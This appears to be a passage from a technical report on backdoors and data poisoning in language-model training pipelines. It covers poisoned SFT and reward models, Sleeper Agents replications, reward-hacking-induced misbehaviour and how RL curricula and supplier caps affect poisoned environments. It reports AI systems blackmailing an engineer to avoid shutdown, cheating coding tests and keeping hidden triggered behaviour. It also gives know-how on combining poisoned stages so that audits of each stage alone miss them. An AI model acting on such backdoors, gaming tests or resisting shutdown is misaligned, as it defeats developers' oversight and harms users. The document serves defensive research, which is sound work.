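*Conditional misalignment* (2026) illustrates why testers should vary the input. The researchers first trained models on insecure code, which can make a model misbehave across many unrelated topics, and then on examples of helpful, honest and harmless (HHH) behaviour. The models could then pass ordinary safety tests but still misbehave when the prompt contained cues from the earlier training. The safety stage had turned a broad tendency to misbehave into something much like a backdoor, though nobody had planted a trigger. A developer who ran only the ordinary tests would have concluded that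 the misbehaviour was gone.

### Clean preference training after poisoned SFT

Sanderson and colleagues tested this most directly, using Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their SFT data contained 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. They poisoned only refusal examples and expressed the amount as a share of those, so "2%" means 90 examples, or less than 0.4% of the SFT data. Those 90 examples produced an attack success rate above 90%, with almost no harmful answers without the trigger.

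The models were then trained with DPO, PPO, or DPO followed by PPO, all on a public set of preference pairs about harmful requests. When those pairs were clean, DPO or PPO alone brought the ASR to nearly zero in every model. For the smallest model, clean DPO gave an ASR of 0% even when 4% of the refusal examples in the SFT stage had been poisoned. The tests used 250 triggered questions, so a count of zero is compatible with a true rate of about 1%. An unpoisoned reward model also gave similar scores to answers with and without the trigger, so the trigger no longer made answers noticeably more harmful.

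The result changed when the attacker also poisoned the second stage. In the DPO pipeline, poisoning 2% of the refusal examples and flipping 0.5% of the preference pairs produced an attack success rate of 60.8%. In the PPO pipeline, poisoning the reward model worked only where supervised fine-tuning had already planted the backdoor. Even then, the attack failed on the 1.7B model when the attacker flipped 10% of the reward model's preference pairs.

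Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates an SFT backdoor without eliminating it, which would make the outcome suppression. Their two-stage experiments don't quite establish this, because the poisoned stage replaced the clean one instead of following it. The poisoned PPO run started from a model whose backdoor was still fully active, so it only had to preserve the behaviour. Nobody tried to restore the backdoor in the model that had lost it under clean PPO.

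The three-stage pipeline is a better test of recovery, and its results suggest the opposite. After poisoned SFT, a clean DPO stage suppressed most of the backdoor, and PPO with 5% of the reward model's pairs poisoned did not restore it. Sanderson and colleagues, who describe the clean DPO stage as a filter, found the same pattern in Llama 8B and Qwen 8B. But a backdoor they planted during DPO persisted through PPO with the same poisoned reward model.

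This is evidence that position matters, because a clean safety stage came between the SFT poison and the later poison, but not between the DPO poison and the later poison. It doesn't prove that clean DPO removed the SFT backdoor. A poisoned reward model can reinforce only behaviour the model produces, so it may fail to recover a behaviour that a few direct examples would bring back.

### Why testing one stage at a time misleads

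A simplified model of RL explains why two weak attacks can succeed together. Suppose that on a triggered input the model either shows the unwanted behaviour or doesn't, that it does so with probability $p = \sigma(z)$, and that training can change only $z$. If the behaviour earns reward $r_1$ and the alternative earns $r_0$, the average reward is $p r_1 + (1-p) r_0$, and its slope is

$$\frac{d}{dz}\,\mathbb{E}[r] = p(1-p)(r_1 - r_0).$$

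The difference $r_1 - r_0$ determines the direction of training, and $p(1-p)$ determines the strength of the training signal. This factor is 0.25 when $p$ is one half but only about 0.001 when $p$ is 0.001, which makes the signal about 250 times weaker.

| SFT data | Reward model | $p$ at the start of PPO | $r_1 - r_0$ | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | Clean | High | Negative | The behaviour fades |
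| Clean | Poisoned | Near zero | Positive | Too few harmful attempts to reinforce |
| Poisoned | Poisoned | High | Positive | The behaviour stays |

Auditing the SFT data and the reward model separately can miss a compromised pipeline, a problem Sanderson and colleagues call the single-attacker illusion. The backdoor disappears when one auditor tests the SFT data with a trusted reward model, and the attack never starts when another tests the reward model with trusted SFT data. Both auditors correctly report an attack success rate near zero.

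DPO differs because its pairs already contain the response to reinforce, so poisoned pairs can implant a backdoor without help from an earlier stage. Testing each stage separately can still mislead. For the smallest model, 4% poison in the SFT refusals looked harmless when the DPO data was clean, but 2% produced an attack success rate of 60.8% when the DPO data also contained a little poison. Relying on a late safety stage to remove earlier poisoning therefore assumes that the stage's own data and rewards are trustworthy.

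The combined danger of poisoning both stages comes mainly from one attacker, or one compromised supplier, who can use the same trigger in each. Sanderson and colleagues also simulated two independent attackers with different triggers. They poisoned 1% of Llama's SFT refusals with one trigger and then used another in the preference data. After DPO, the clean reward model gave answers to untriggered questions an average score of 1.14, compared with 0.44 with the SFT trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger. After PPO, the SFT trigger made no measurable difference. The second attacker's poison therefore did little to preserve the first attacker's backdoor.

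In the simplified model, a tampered verifier under GRPO would have the same effect as the poisoned reward model, because it would change the sign of $r_1 - r_0$. A supplier of both SFT records and verifiers could then cause the same problem, though nobody has tested this.

### Sleeper Agents and attempts to repeat it

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) popularised the idea that a backdoor might survive safety training. The researchers planted backdoors in Anthropic models and then applied standard safety training: RL towards helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, SFT on examples of it, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that produce bad behaviour and penalises the model for it. The backdoors often survived, depending on the size of the model, the kind of safety training and whether the model had learned to reason in writing. Zhan and colleagues note that one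 version, which wrote vulnerable code when it saw its trigger, still did so after PPO safety training.

Researchers later rebuilt the experiment with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. They made five backdoored models, each of which responded to its trigger with a fixed hostile phrase 100% of the time. SFT on ordinary prompts with helpful answers mostly eliminated the backdoor in one model and failed to do so in the other four. The same training removed the backdoors from three more models, built by other groups, with little loss of capability.

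Clean training worked better when the researchers kept the ordinary prompts but trained the models to answer in the style of a pirate. This eliminated or mostly eliminated the backdoor in four of the five models. The fifth, an 8-billion-parameter model, kept its backdoor even when the researchers trained all its weights at learning rates that did unacceptable damage to its other abilities. Details such as the choice of optimiser also affected the results, and some of the effects were the opposite of the original findings.

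Pirate training had nothing to do with safety and presumably never included the trigger. It probably worked better because it changed how the model answered everything, including triggered inputs. But the backdoor returned when the researchers trained a pirate model to speak normally again, so by the definitions above, the pirate training had suppressed the backdoor.

In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the clean SFT and reappeared later with no change in the training. The researchers could not explain or predict this, and it happened at moderate as well as high learning rates. The original claim that backdoors can survive safety training therefore still stands, but survival looks less dependable than *Sleeper Agents* alone would suggest, and a backdoor that disappears may return.

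### When the safety data do contain the behaviour

An ongoing project tested whether SFT, DPO, GRPO and PPO could remove a hidden habit when the developer knew exactly what to correct. The researchers trained three models to answer multiple-choice questions by exploiting a cue in the prompt: a piece of grading code, a metadata field containing the answer, or an authority's stated opinion. After three passes of poisoned SFT, the models followed the cue on 98.5–100% of questions. The cleanup training used questions with the same cues but favoured the correct answers.

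The table gives the fall in that rate, in percentage points, as a range over the three habits.

| Cleanup method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 63–74 | 88–94 | 88–90 |
| GRPO | 0 | 0–57 | 0–1 |
| PPO | 0 | 0–75 | 0–2 |
| DPO | 0–4 | 0–3 | 1–68 |

The researchers describe this as a suppression hierarchy, with SFT at the top. For one habit in Llama, GRPO cut the rate by 82 and 77 points with two random seeds but did not reduce it with a third.

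The formula with $p(1-p)$ explains the RL failures, because the gradient vanishes when $p$, the probability of following the cue, is near one as well as near zero. In the failed runs, every attempt in a group followed the cue, so the advantages in GRPO were all zero.

DPO fails for another reason. Its loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right),$$

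where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model at the start of DPO and $\beta$ sets how quickly the loss responds to a change. Say the good answer $y^+$ starts with a probability of one in a billion and the bad answer $y^-$ with nearly all the rest. Training raises the good answer to one in ten thousand, a factor of 100,000. With $\beta = 0.5$, the loss falls from 0.69 to about 0.003, and training has almost nothing left to correct. The model still gives the bad answer more than 99.9% of the time. A developer watching the loss would think that the stage had worked.

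SFT avoids both problems because it directly raises the probability of the good answer, whether or not the model would have tried it. The researchers compared one of the models with a copy that had never learned the habit. After SFT cleanup, the model followed the cues 26–34% of the time, against 33–44% for the copy. The copy's rate isn't zero because the cue sometimes coincides with the answer a model would give anyway. After the cleanup, further ordinary training by SFT or GRPO lowered the average rate, and further DPO raised it by only about 4 points, with large variation between runs. This comes closer to removal than the other results here, but nobody tried to bring the habit back on purpose.

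Two features of the project limit what a developer can learn from it. The researchers knew the cue and put it in the cleanup data, which nobody could do for an unknown trigger. The GPT-OSS model also followed the three cues on 89–98% of questions before the researchers implanted anything, so its results show how well each method changes an existing tendency but provide little evidence about undoing recent poisoning.

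### Reconciling near-complete suppression with survival

These findings seem to contradict each other. Clean DPO eliminated the backdoor in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, even though their preference data presumably did not contain the trigger. It had almost no effect in most of the cleanup comparison, where the cleanup data did contain the cue.

The most likely reason is the strength of the implant. Sanderson and colleagues made one pass through SFT data containing at most 180 poisoned refusals and more than 4,300 clean ones. Their models could refuse the same questions without the trigger, so the good answer was probably never hard to recover. In the cleanup comparison, three passes through 2,000 questions that all taught the bad behaviour made it close to certain. The Llama replications of *Sleeper Agents* fit this explanation, since longer implanting generally produced backdoors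 that better resisted later SFT.

The kind of behaviour also affects whether a late safety stage removes it. Sanderson and colleagues planted a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, then trained the model on preferences about harmful requests. This safety stage trained almost the exact opposite of the backdoor behaviour, and the trigger was only a small addition to a familiar kind of question. In *Sleeper Agents* and its replications, the response to the trigger was unrelated to the behaviour trained by the safety data.

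This suggests a *coverage hypothesis*: a safety stage filters out behaviours that its prompts elicit and its rewards or examples disfavour, and leaves other behaviours mostly unchanged. The prompts must include situations similar enough to the triggered ones for the training to carry over, but they don't need the exact trigger, since clean DPO worked for Sanderson and colleagues without it.

| Later training | How close it comes to the implanted behaviour | What happened |
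|---|---|---|
| DPO or PPO on harmful requests (Sanderson and colleagues) | Same kind of request, no trigger | ASR near zero |
| SFT on ordinary helpful answers (Llama replications) | Ordinary prompts, no trigger | Failed on four of five models |
| SFT on pirate-style answers (Llama replications) | Ordinary prompts, no trigger | Worked on four of five models, but recoverable |
| SFT on questions with the cue (cleanup comparison) | Same questions and cue | Rate fell by 63–94 points |
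| GRPO or PPO on questions with the cue (cleanup comparison) | Same questions and cue | Often no change |
| SFT on HHH examples (*Conditional misalignment*) | General good behaviour, without the earlier cues | Passed ordinary tests, failed with the cues |

Rows one, two, four and six fit the hypothesis, so coverage seems to help. It does not seem to be necessary, because pirate training had a large effect without covering the behaviour. It does not seem to be sufficient either, because RL often had no effect despite covering the behaviour completely.

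### Chat training and agents that use tools

Many RL environments train models to use tools, so it matters whether safety training done in conversation still works when the model acts as an agent. A model may learn to refuse a request in words and still carry it out with a tool call.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tests whether refusal in text carries over to tool calls, using 2,304 prompts in four high-stakes domains. A fixed program checks whether the model takes any of 20 forbidden actions. The main measure counts only cases that the model refused in chat, so a model that rarely refuses can't distort it. The researchers found that refusal in text does not reliably carry over. They cite similar results from Cartagena and Teixeira, who posed each harmful request once in plain chat and once with tools available.

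Safety training on text sometimes transfers to tool use, but not reliably. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), researchers trained open models to refuse harmful requests in text, with no tool calls in the training data, and tested them on 296 behaviours not included in the training. For three combinations of model and training recipe, the training also reduced harmful tool use while leaving the tested harmless use intact. The same recipe did not achieve both on every model. The study was a pilot with one random seed, so even the successful results need to be replicated.

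Anthropic found the same problem in a commercial model. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) examine a test in which Claude 4, acting as an agent in a fictional company, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. They considered whether the safety training had accidentally encouraged this behaviour, whether the behaviour had spread from other training, and whether the safety training had failed to cover such situations. They now think the last explanation is mostly right. Nearly all the safety data at the time consisted of chat without tools, and they suspect that the model fell back on patterns from pretraining in unfamiliar settings. Nobody had implanted the behaviour, but it is an example of one that a safety stage missed.

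Kutasov and colleagues added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to some of the chat environments used for safety RL. They left the users' requests unchanged, and the tools were never useful for answering them. Behaviour on the agentic tests still improved faster than with the plain chat environments. The researchers describe the gain as small but significant. This supports the coverage hypothesis fairly directly, because the change made the training more like the tests without adding new harmful requests.

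In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), researchers gave models knowledge of ways to cheat and trained them in Anthropic's own coding environments. Models that learned to cheat there also misbehaved on unrelated tests. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, report that the misbehaviour extended to realistic agentic tasks, and that diversified safety training was among the remedies that worked. One would expect more varied training to help if narrower safety data leave gaps.

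The amount of misbehaviour a safety stage would have to deal with is less certain. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute using open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Most of their models learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. The highest rate for any model, averaged over several tests, was 14.8%. Most of that model's total came from one test, which gave it a chance to frame a colleague and had a rate of 71%. Researchers who trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on a more varied set of flawed coding environments, without first teaching them about the cheats, found frequent cheating and essentially no wider misbehaviour.

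Golechha and colleagues took most of their results from a checkpoint just after cheating had peaked, so those results describe the model that would enter a safety stage and don't measure what that stage would do. The differences between the three projects suggest that a flawed environment can leave anything from a narrow coding habit to a broad disposition, and these call for different safety data. For example, more training on refusing harmful chat requests would probably do little to stop a model from tampering with tests.

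### Objections to the coverage hypothesis

Some of Anthropic's own results count against a simple version of the hypothesis. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios that closely resembled the agentic tests, each with an example of good behaviour. Despite this close coverage, misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, it fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such answers reduced it to about 1%.

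A dataset that looked nothing like the tests then produced the same improvement. In this dataset, a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice in an ordinary chat. Three million tokens of these chats worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the tests, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment. Similarity of format therefore matters less than the table might suggest. The model may apply what it learns about *why* an action is wrong to settings that the safety data never mention.

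This result is more encouraging for broad dispositions than for backdoors. A model that blackmails an engineer is making a recognisable ethical choice, so better ethical reasoning can change that choice. A backdoor that makes a model leave out a security check may involve no such reasoning, and nobody has tested whether advice of this kind affects such a backdoor.

Model size is another difficulty, because larger models seem to be at greater risk in some cases and lower risk in others. The smallest model that Sanderson and colleagues tested resisted the combined SFT and reward-model attack, while larger ones did not. In the replications of *Sleeper Agents*, however, nobody could train the backdoor out of one small model. Eshuijs and colleagues examined size systematically in a related setting. They used GRPO to train 11 safety-tuned models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in environments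 where some simulated users rated harmful advice or flattery more highly. When the model acted as a therapist, larger models learned less harmful behaviour (a rank correlation of −0.84 with size). When it acted as a general adviser or answered political questions, they learned more (0.81 and 0.72 respectively).

The same paper found that most standard safety benchmarks did not predict which models would go wrong. A high safety score before training in a poisoned environment is therefore weak evidence that the model will resist it.

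Results for different training methods are also mixed. SFT worked best in the cleanup comparison, but SFT on generic helpful answers often failed in the replications. Preference training succeeded on a fairly weak backdoor and failed on behaviours the model showed almost every time. No published experiment has changed only what the safety data cover while holding fixed the implanted behaviour, its strength and the amount of safety training. Without one, the coverage hypothesis is a reasonable guide to which behaviours a stage is likely to miss, but developers can't use it to predict how much of a covered behaviour will remain.

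### Safety training before or alongside the poison

In pipelines such as OLMo 3's, most of the safety data come before RL, so the question is whether safety training stops the model from learning the behaviour during RL.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) gave OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b unusually thorough safety training. They wrote a short constitution, with rules such as avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation, and trained the model on documents about the rules, on examples that followed them, and by RL with a second model as judge. They then ran RL that rewarded the model for answering harmful requests in a particular style and penalised it for giving harmful answers to the same requests without that style. This is close to a backdoor from a poisoned environment, although the researchers controlled the whole reward.

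The original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 8% of triggered requests at the start and 82% after 60 steps. The models with the extra safety training reached 60% in the same number of steps and had caught up by step 120. Harmful answers to plain requests barely rose in the original model, so tests without the trigger would have missed almost all of the change.

The researchers also gave the safety reward during the same RL run, on some of the other prompts. This slowed the learning further, but by 120 steps the models still gave harmful answers to 65% of triggered requests. Clean preference training had eliminated the backdoor of Sanderson and colleagues, even though it too presumably lacked the trigger, but nothing was still rewarding the triggered behaviour at that stage. Safety training on similar requests may carry over to triggered ones unless poisoned tasks keep rewarding the opposite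 behaviour.

A model trained on a constitution without the rule against harm learned the behaviour about as slowly as models trained with the rule, so the rule did not cause the delay. In this case, the protection seems to have come from the training in general rather than its content. The rules did affect how the models reasoned. The models argued that the rules didn't apply to the case at hand before 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model.

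In a second test, Khursheed and colleagues used RL to train models in coding environments that could be cheated. The original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. The models trained on the constitution also learned to cheat, and continuing to reward adherence to the constitution during this RL did not reduce the cheating. They still cheated less than the original model on short writing tasks with an obvious loophole in the grading. Safety training therefore kept some effect on text tasks but did not prevent cheating in the agentic coding tasks where the bad reward applied.

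These results suggest that earlier safety training, one of the obstacles to a late attack, gives only limited protection. With gpt-oss-20b, that protection lasted between 60 and 120 steps, far fewer than the 750 to 2,300 steps in OLMo 3's RL stage. It could last longer in practice, because a real poisoned environment would usually supply a much smaller share of the reward than the one here.

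## How the order of tasks within a stage changes the outcome

Developers often control the order and frequency of tasks within an RL stage, known as the curriculum. The share of the reward that comes from a poisoned environment can therefore change from step to step. One curriculum might concentrate a supplier's tasks in the last few hundred steps, while another might drop them halfway through, and the pipeline diagram would look the same in both cases.

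When a developer moves from SFT to RL, the data, the learning-rate schedule and the training method all change together. Within a stage, usually only the choice of tasks changes. Tasks that have separate stages in one model's training may share a stage in another's. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), a white paper on a family of open models, reports that NVIDIA's previous models trained on different tasks in separate stages, whereas the Nemotron 3 models train on all of their RL tasks at once. With separate stages, other stages could follow a poisoned environment, but when a model trains on all its RL tasks together, the poisoned tasks can come up until the last step unless the curriculum moves them earlier.

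### How RL curricula work

Many curricula run from easy to hard, including the one described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). NVIDIA first had the SFT checkpoint attempt every RL task and removed the tasks it always solved. It then sampled batches to match a bell-shaped target distribution of pass rates in each domain, and lowered the centre of that distribution linearly during training. The model therefore started on tasks that the SFT checkpoint usually solved and ended on tasks that it seldom solved. When progress levelled off, NVIDIA measured the pass rates again with the best RL checkpoint and built a new schedule. NVIDIA reports that the curriculum kept learning stable across domains, compared with random sampling at the same domain ratios.

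Fixed measures of difficulty go out of date as the model improves. *MATCH* (2026), a paper on training models to use tools, criticizes an earlier method for selecting tasks between fixed thresholds, because the selected tasks increasingly differ from the ones the model can still learn from. Other systems therefore adjust the tasks to the model's current success rate. *AdaCuRL* (2025) sorts tasks from easy to hard but adds harder ones only as the average accuracy reward rises.

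*UI-Mate* (2026), which trains models to operate graphical interfaces, divides each batch into two parts. The base part has the same mix of application domains as the training set, and the adaptive part draws from domains where the model has recently done badly. A domain can receive adaptive samples only if it has enough valid attempts and few environment errors, so that application crashes aren't counted as weaknesses in the model.

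Developers can also introduce tasks in phases. *Composition-RL* (2026) trains on ordinary mathematics problems, then on problems composed from two of them, then from three. The first two phases together beat training directly on the composed set by 3.0% on average, and the third phase added another 2.0%.

A phase that is over may still supply tasks. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) gives each environment five levels, numbered 0 to 4, and takes away some of the model's aids at each one. When an environment has reached level $r$, a share $p_{\text{cur}}$ of its samples comes from that level. Each earlier level $h$ gets

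$$(1 - p_{\text{cur}})\,\frac{e^{-\alpha(r-h)}}{\sum_{j<r} e^{-\alpha(r-j)}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how quickly old levels fade. With $p_{\text{cur}} = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 1$ (numbers chosen for illustration), level 0 still supplies about 1.3% of the samples at level 4. Poison that sits only in level 0 would thus keep contributing until the end of the stage.

### Poison placed first, last or throughout

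The clearest experiments on how the position of poisoned data affects training used SFT, not RL. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 or 10,000 examples, in a single pass with batches of 32. The poisoned examples taught the model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. An equal number of examples taught it to refuse such requests without the trigger, and the rest were harmless instructions. The researchers either shuffled all the examples or put the poisoned examples and the refusals in one block at the beginning or end of training.

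| Position of the poison | Constant learning rate | Learning rate falling steadily to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | Most effective | About as effective |
| All at the beginning | Mostly ineffective | Mostly ineffective |
| All at the end | About as effective as spreading, from roughly 100 poisoned examples | Much less effective |

When the poisoned examples came early, the clean examples that followed gradually removed the backdoor. In longer runs, about 100,000 clean examples reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to nearly zero, no matter how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

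With very few poisoned examples, the ranking of first and last reversed: twenty were enough at the beginning but not at the end, which surprised Souly and colleagues. Poisoning at the end also took more poisoned examples in the 10,000-example runs than in the 1,000-example runs, so the harmless training beforehand seems to have made the backdoor harder to learn. The researchers have no good explanation for this.

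Poisoning had a weak effect at the end of the falling schedule because the learning rate was close to zero by then. In a run of 10,000 examples, 100 poisoned examples and their 100 refusals fill the last 2%. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero, it averages 1% of its starting value over that block, compared with 50% for examples spread through the run. The late examples therefore move the weights about a fiftieth as far. Keeping the learning rate constant removes this protection.

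These experiments changed the density of the poison along with its position. A block of 200 examples fills only six or seven batches, whereas 100 poisoned examples scattered among 10,000 fall in about 86 different batches. If a backdoor needs many successive updates on poisoned data, as Souly and colleagues suspect, that alone would favour spreading the poison out. The ASR also depends on which poisoned examples are used. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) kept the model, clean data, trigger, behaviour and poison count the same and found ASRs from 3% to 80% across different sets of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues report the median of five runs, which helps, but a small difference between two orderings would still be weak evidence that order matters.

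The same group found that the position of the poison hardly mattered in continued pretraining. They took checkpoints from about a quarter, half and nearly all of the way through the pretraining of a 6.9-billion-parameter model and trained each on poisoned batches at the same learning rate. All three had a high attack success rate after four batches. When the last of these models was then pretrained on clean data, its attack success rate fell only slowly, but the backdoor soon stopped responding to strings that merely resembled the trigger. Early poison may be harder to detect because fewer inputs trigger the backdoor by accident.

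The order of later clean tasks made little difference in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026). A backdoor designed to persist had an attack success rate of 100% after two rounds of clean SFT in one order and 98% in the other. Because both rates are so near the maximum, this result can't show whether order matters for weaker backdoors.

The result for early poison may not apply to RL, because it was clean SFT that eroded the poison's effect here, and clean RL left the backdoors studied by Zhan and colleagues and by Boisvert and colleagues almost intact. The effect of a poisoned environment in the first tenth of an RL stage could well survive the other nine tenths.

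### What a success-rate curriculum would do to a poisoned environment

No published experiment seems to test an adaptive curriculum on a poisoned environment, so the following is inference from how the samplers work.

Suppose the verifier is sound and a poisoned task gives reward only when the unwanted behaviour appears. The success rate on the task, $s$, is then the rate of the behaviour. Some adaptive samplers favour tasks with mixed results (represented here by a sampling weight of $s(1-s)$), and others favour tasks the model often fails (represented by $1-s$). The table compares a poisoned task with a clean task that the model solves half the time.

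| Success rate on the poisoned task | Sampling relative to the clean task, favouring mixed results | Favouring weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.08 times | 1.96 times |
| 20% | 0.64 times | 1.6 times |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.36 times | 0.2 times |
| 99% | 0.04 times | 0.02 times |

At the start, while the misbehaviour is rare, a sampler that favours tasks with mixed results would nearly ignore the poisoned task, and one with a hard lower threshold would drop it. A sampler that favours tasks the model does badly on would treat its reluctance to misbehave as a missing skill and show the poisoned task about twice as often as the clean one. The model would learn nothing from most of those extra groups, but each one is another chance for the misbehaviour to appear and earn reward.

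Once the behaviour earns reward, the success rate $s$ rises. Under the mixed-results rule, a higher $s$ brings more samples, which raise $s$ further. This feedback loop stops when $s$ passes one half. Under the weakness rule, sampling falls steadily as $s$ rises, so no such loop forms.

Near the end, both kinds of sampler would drop the poisoned task because the model has mastered it. Guo and colleagues saw the spread of rewards shrink on their poisoned tasks, which is the signal such a sampler would react to, although they were not testing a curriculum. Other tasks would then fill the rest of the stage, so the last poisoned update would come earlier than under shuffling.

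If later training weakened the behaviour, though, $s$ would fall, and a sampler that kept checking old tasks would start selecting this one again. The curriculum would then maintain the backdoor as it does any other skill the model starts to forget.

A schedule like NVIDIA's would act differently, because it uses pass rates from before RL. Suppose the target pass rates follow a bell curve whose centre falls from 90% to 10% over the run, with a standard deviation of 15 points. If the training set has tasks at every level of difficulty, about 95% of the samples of a task with a 5% pass rate would fall in the last third of the run. The schedule would therefore put a poisoned task that rewards a rare behaviour near the end, as if the task were difficult. If NVIDIA measured the pass rates again after the model had learned the behaviour, the task would count as easy, so the new schedule would put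 it near the beginning or leave it out.

If an altered verifier accepts careless patches as well as sound ones, the success rate is higher from the start. The sampler would then treat the environment as easier than it is and move on sooner, which would limit the damage somewhat.

The outcome also depends heavily on whether the sampler tracks single tasks or whole domains. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 tasks in a domain are poisoned, and the model succeeds 5% of the time on those and 60% of the time on the other 980. The domain's average is 58.9%, barely below the 60% it would be without the poisoned tasks. With a domain-level sampler like UI-Mate's, how often the poisoned tasks appear would then depend on the model's success rate on the clean ones. If one supplier provides the whole domain, the model's results on that supplier's tasks determine how much of the adaptive part the supplier gets.

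### Which logs would show it

To see these patterns, a developer needs a log of how many groups each task contributed in each part of the run, the task's success rate over time, and why the sampler added or dropped it each time. The log also has to include the groups that the trainer discards, because they are the only record of the early phase in which every attempt fails.

If a supplier owns 5% of the tasks and provides 2% of the groups in the first third of the stage, 14% in the second and 3% in the last, the model probably learned something specific to that supplier's tasks during the second third. An honest supplier of difficult tasks would produce the same curve, so the developer needs to check the model's scores on similar tasks from other suppliers. If the model has learned a general skill, those scores should rise at about the same time. If they don't, it may have learned a quirk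 of the format, a way to cheat the verifier, or a planted behaviour.

Scoring the attempts again with a second verifier would expose most cheating, but not poison like that in Guo and colleagues' work, where the rewarded attempts did solve the task. To find that kind of poison, somebody has to read the attempts from the period when the success rate rose and check what they contain besides the solution.

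An adaptive sampler also distorts the record of success rates, because tasks it stops selecting are no longer measured. *DeliveryGym* (2026), which trains an agent to plan and carry out simulated delivery shifts, addresses this by running the same 16 fixed probes for each skill under both adaptive and uniform sampling. Running a similar set of fixed tasks from every supplier at regular intervals, and never using them for updates, would give a success-rate curve that doesn't depend on which tasks the sampler selects.

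### Shuffling, fixed schedules and supplier caps

Shuffling is the easiest policy to audit because it spreads every supplier's tasks over the run in the same way, so a difference between two suppliers can't come from the positions of their tasks. But it also arranges poisoned tasks in the way that worked best for the attacker in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, and it reduces capability somewhat. In DeliveryGym, the adaptive curriculum earned 18% more than uniform sampling after 100 updates, though that figure comes from one simulated job and may not hold elsewhere.

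Mixing poisoned data with clean data can also strengthen the poison's effect. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) used SFT to train a small model on 5,000 lists of numbers from a copy of the model instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and every prompt contained the same user name. The trained model never answered in German. A model trained on the same lists mixed with 100,000 clean ones, from prompts without that name, answered in German 72% of the time when the name appeared and never when it didn't. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone, to match the number of steps used for the mixture, had no effect.

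Their explanation is that the poisoned lists alone don't tell the model whether the German goes with the task or with the name, and the clean lists settle the question. In a simplified regression model, the strength of the backdoor is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples and $q$ measures how similar the clean tasks are to the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ express how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. With the paper's illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give $L \approx 0.03$ alone and $L \approx 0.76$ with 100,000 closely matching clean ones. If the clean data are unrelated, $q$ is zero and $L$ stays at 0.03. In the experiment, too, replacing all the clean lists with general instructions brought the rate back to 0%.

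A developer who tests one supplier's data in isolation could therefore find no backdoor and still get one from the full mixture. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify the source, such as a supplier's own prompt template, before mixing, but they haven't tested this. They also didn't vary the order of the data, so it isn't known whether clean examples in a separate phase would have the same effect. It also isn't known whether any of this happens in RL.

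With a fixed schedule, the developer can decide in advance which environments come last. It could start with bought environments and finish with ones it built itself. That would help more against broad habits, such as careless coding, than against backdoors, which clean RL tends not to remove. The schedule should set each supplier's position directly, because if it sorts by difficulty alone, the pass rates determine which supplier's tasks come last. A fixed schedule may reduce capability less than shuffling would. In DeliveryGym, the adaptive curriculum beat a static one by 10%.

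A cap on each supplier limits how much the model trains on that supplier's tasks but doesn't set their order, so a developer can combine caps with either policy or with an adaptive sampler. The cap needs to apply to the groups the model trains on, because an adaptive sampler can raise a supplier's share of training far above its share of the tasks. Suppose a sampler like UI-Mate's gives half of each batch to weak domains, and the only weak domain belongs to a supplier with 5% of the tasks. That supplier would get all of that half and 5% of the other half, or 52.5% of the batch. A cap of 10% over any 50 consecutive steps would prevent this and still let the sampler double the supplier's usual share.

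A cap on each supplier's share of groups won't keep out a small attack if the cap is loose enough to be practical. Guo and colleagues used 200 poisoned tasks, which produced 1,000 groups over five passes. A stage of 1,000 steps with 256 groups per step has 256,000 groups, so a supplier held to 2% could contribute 5,120. Keeping every supplier below 1,000 groups would require a cap of about 0.4%, and the developer would need more than 250 suppliers to fill the stage.

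## How the choice of checkpoint affects what is released

A training run saves many checkpoints, but the developer releases only one of them or a model built from several. If the developer adds a poisoned environment halfway through a stage, it can affect every later checkpoint but no earlier one. The choice of checkpoint can therefore determine whether the released model has the behaviour that the environment taught, although developers usually make that choice for other reasons.

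### How developers pick a checkpoint

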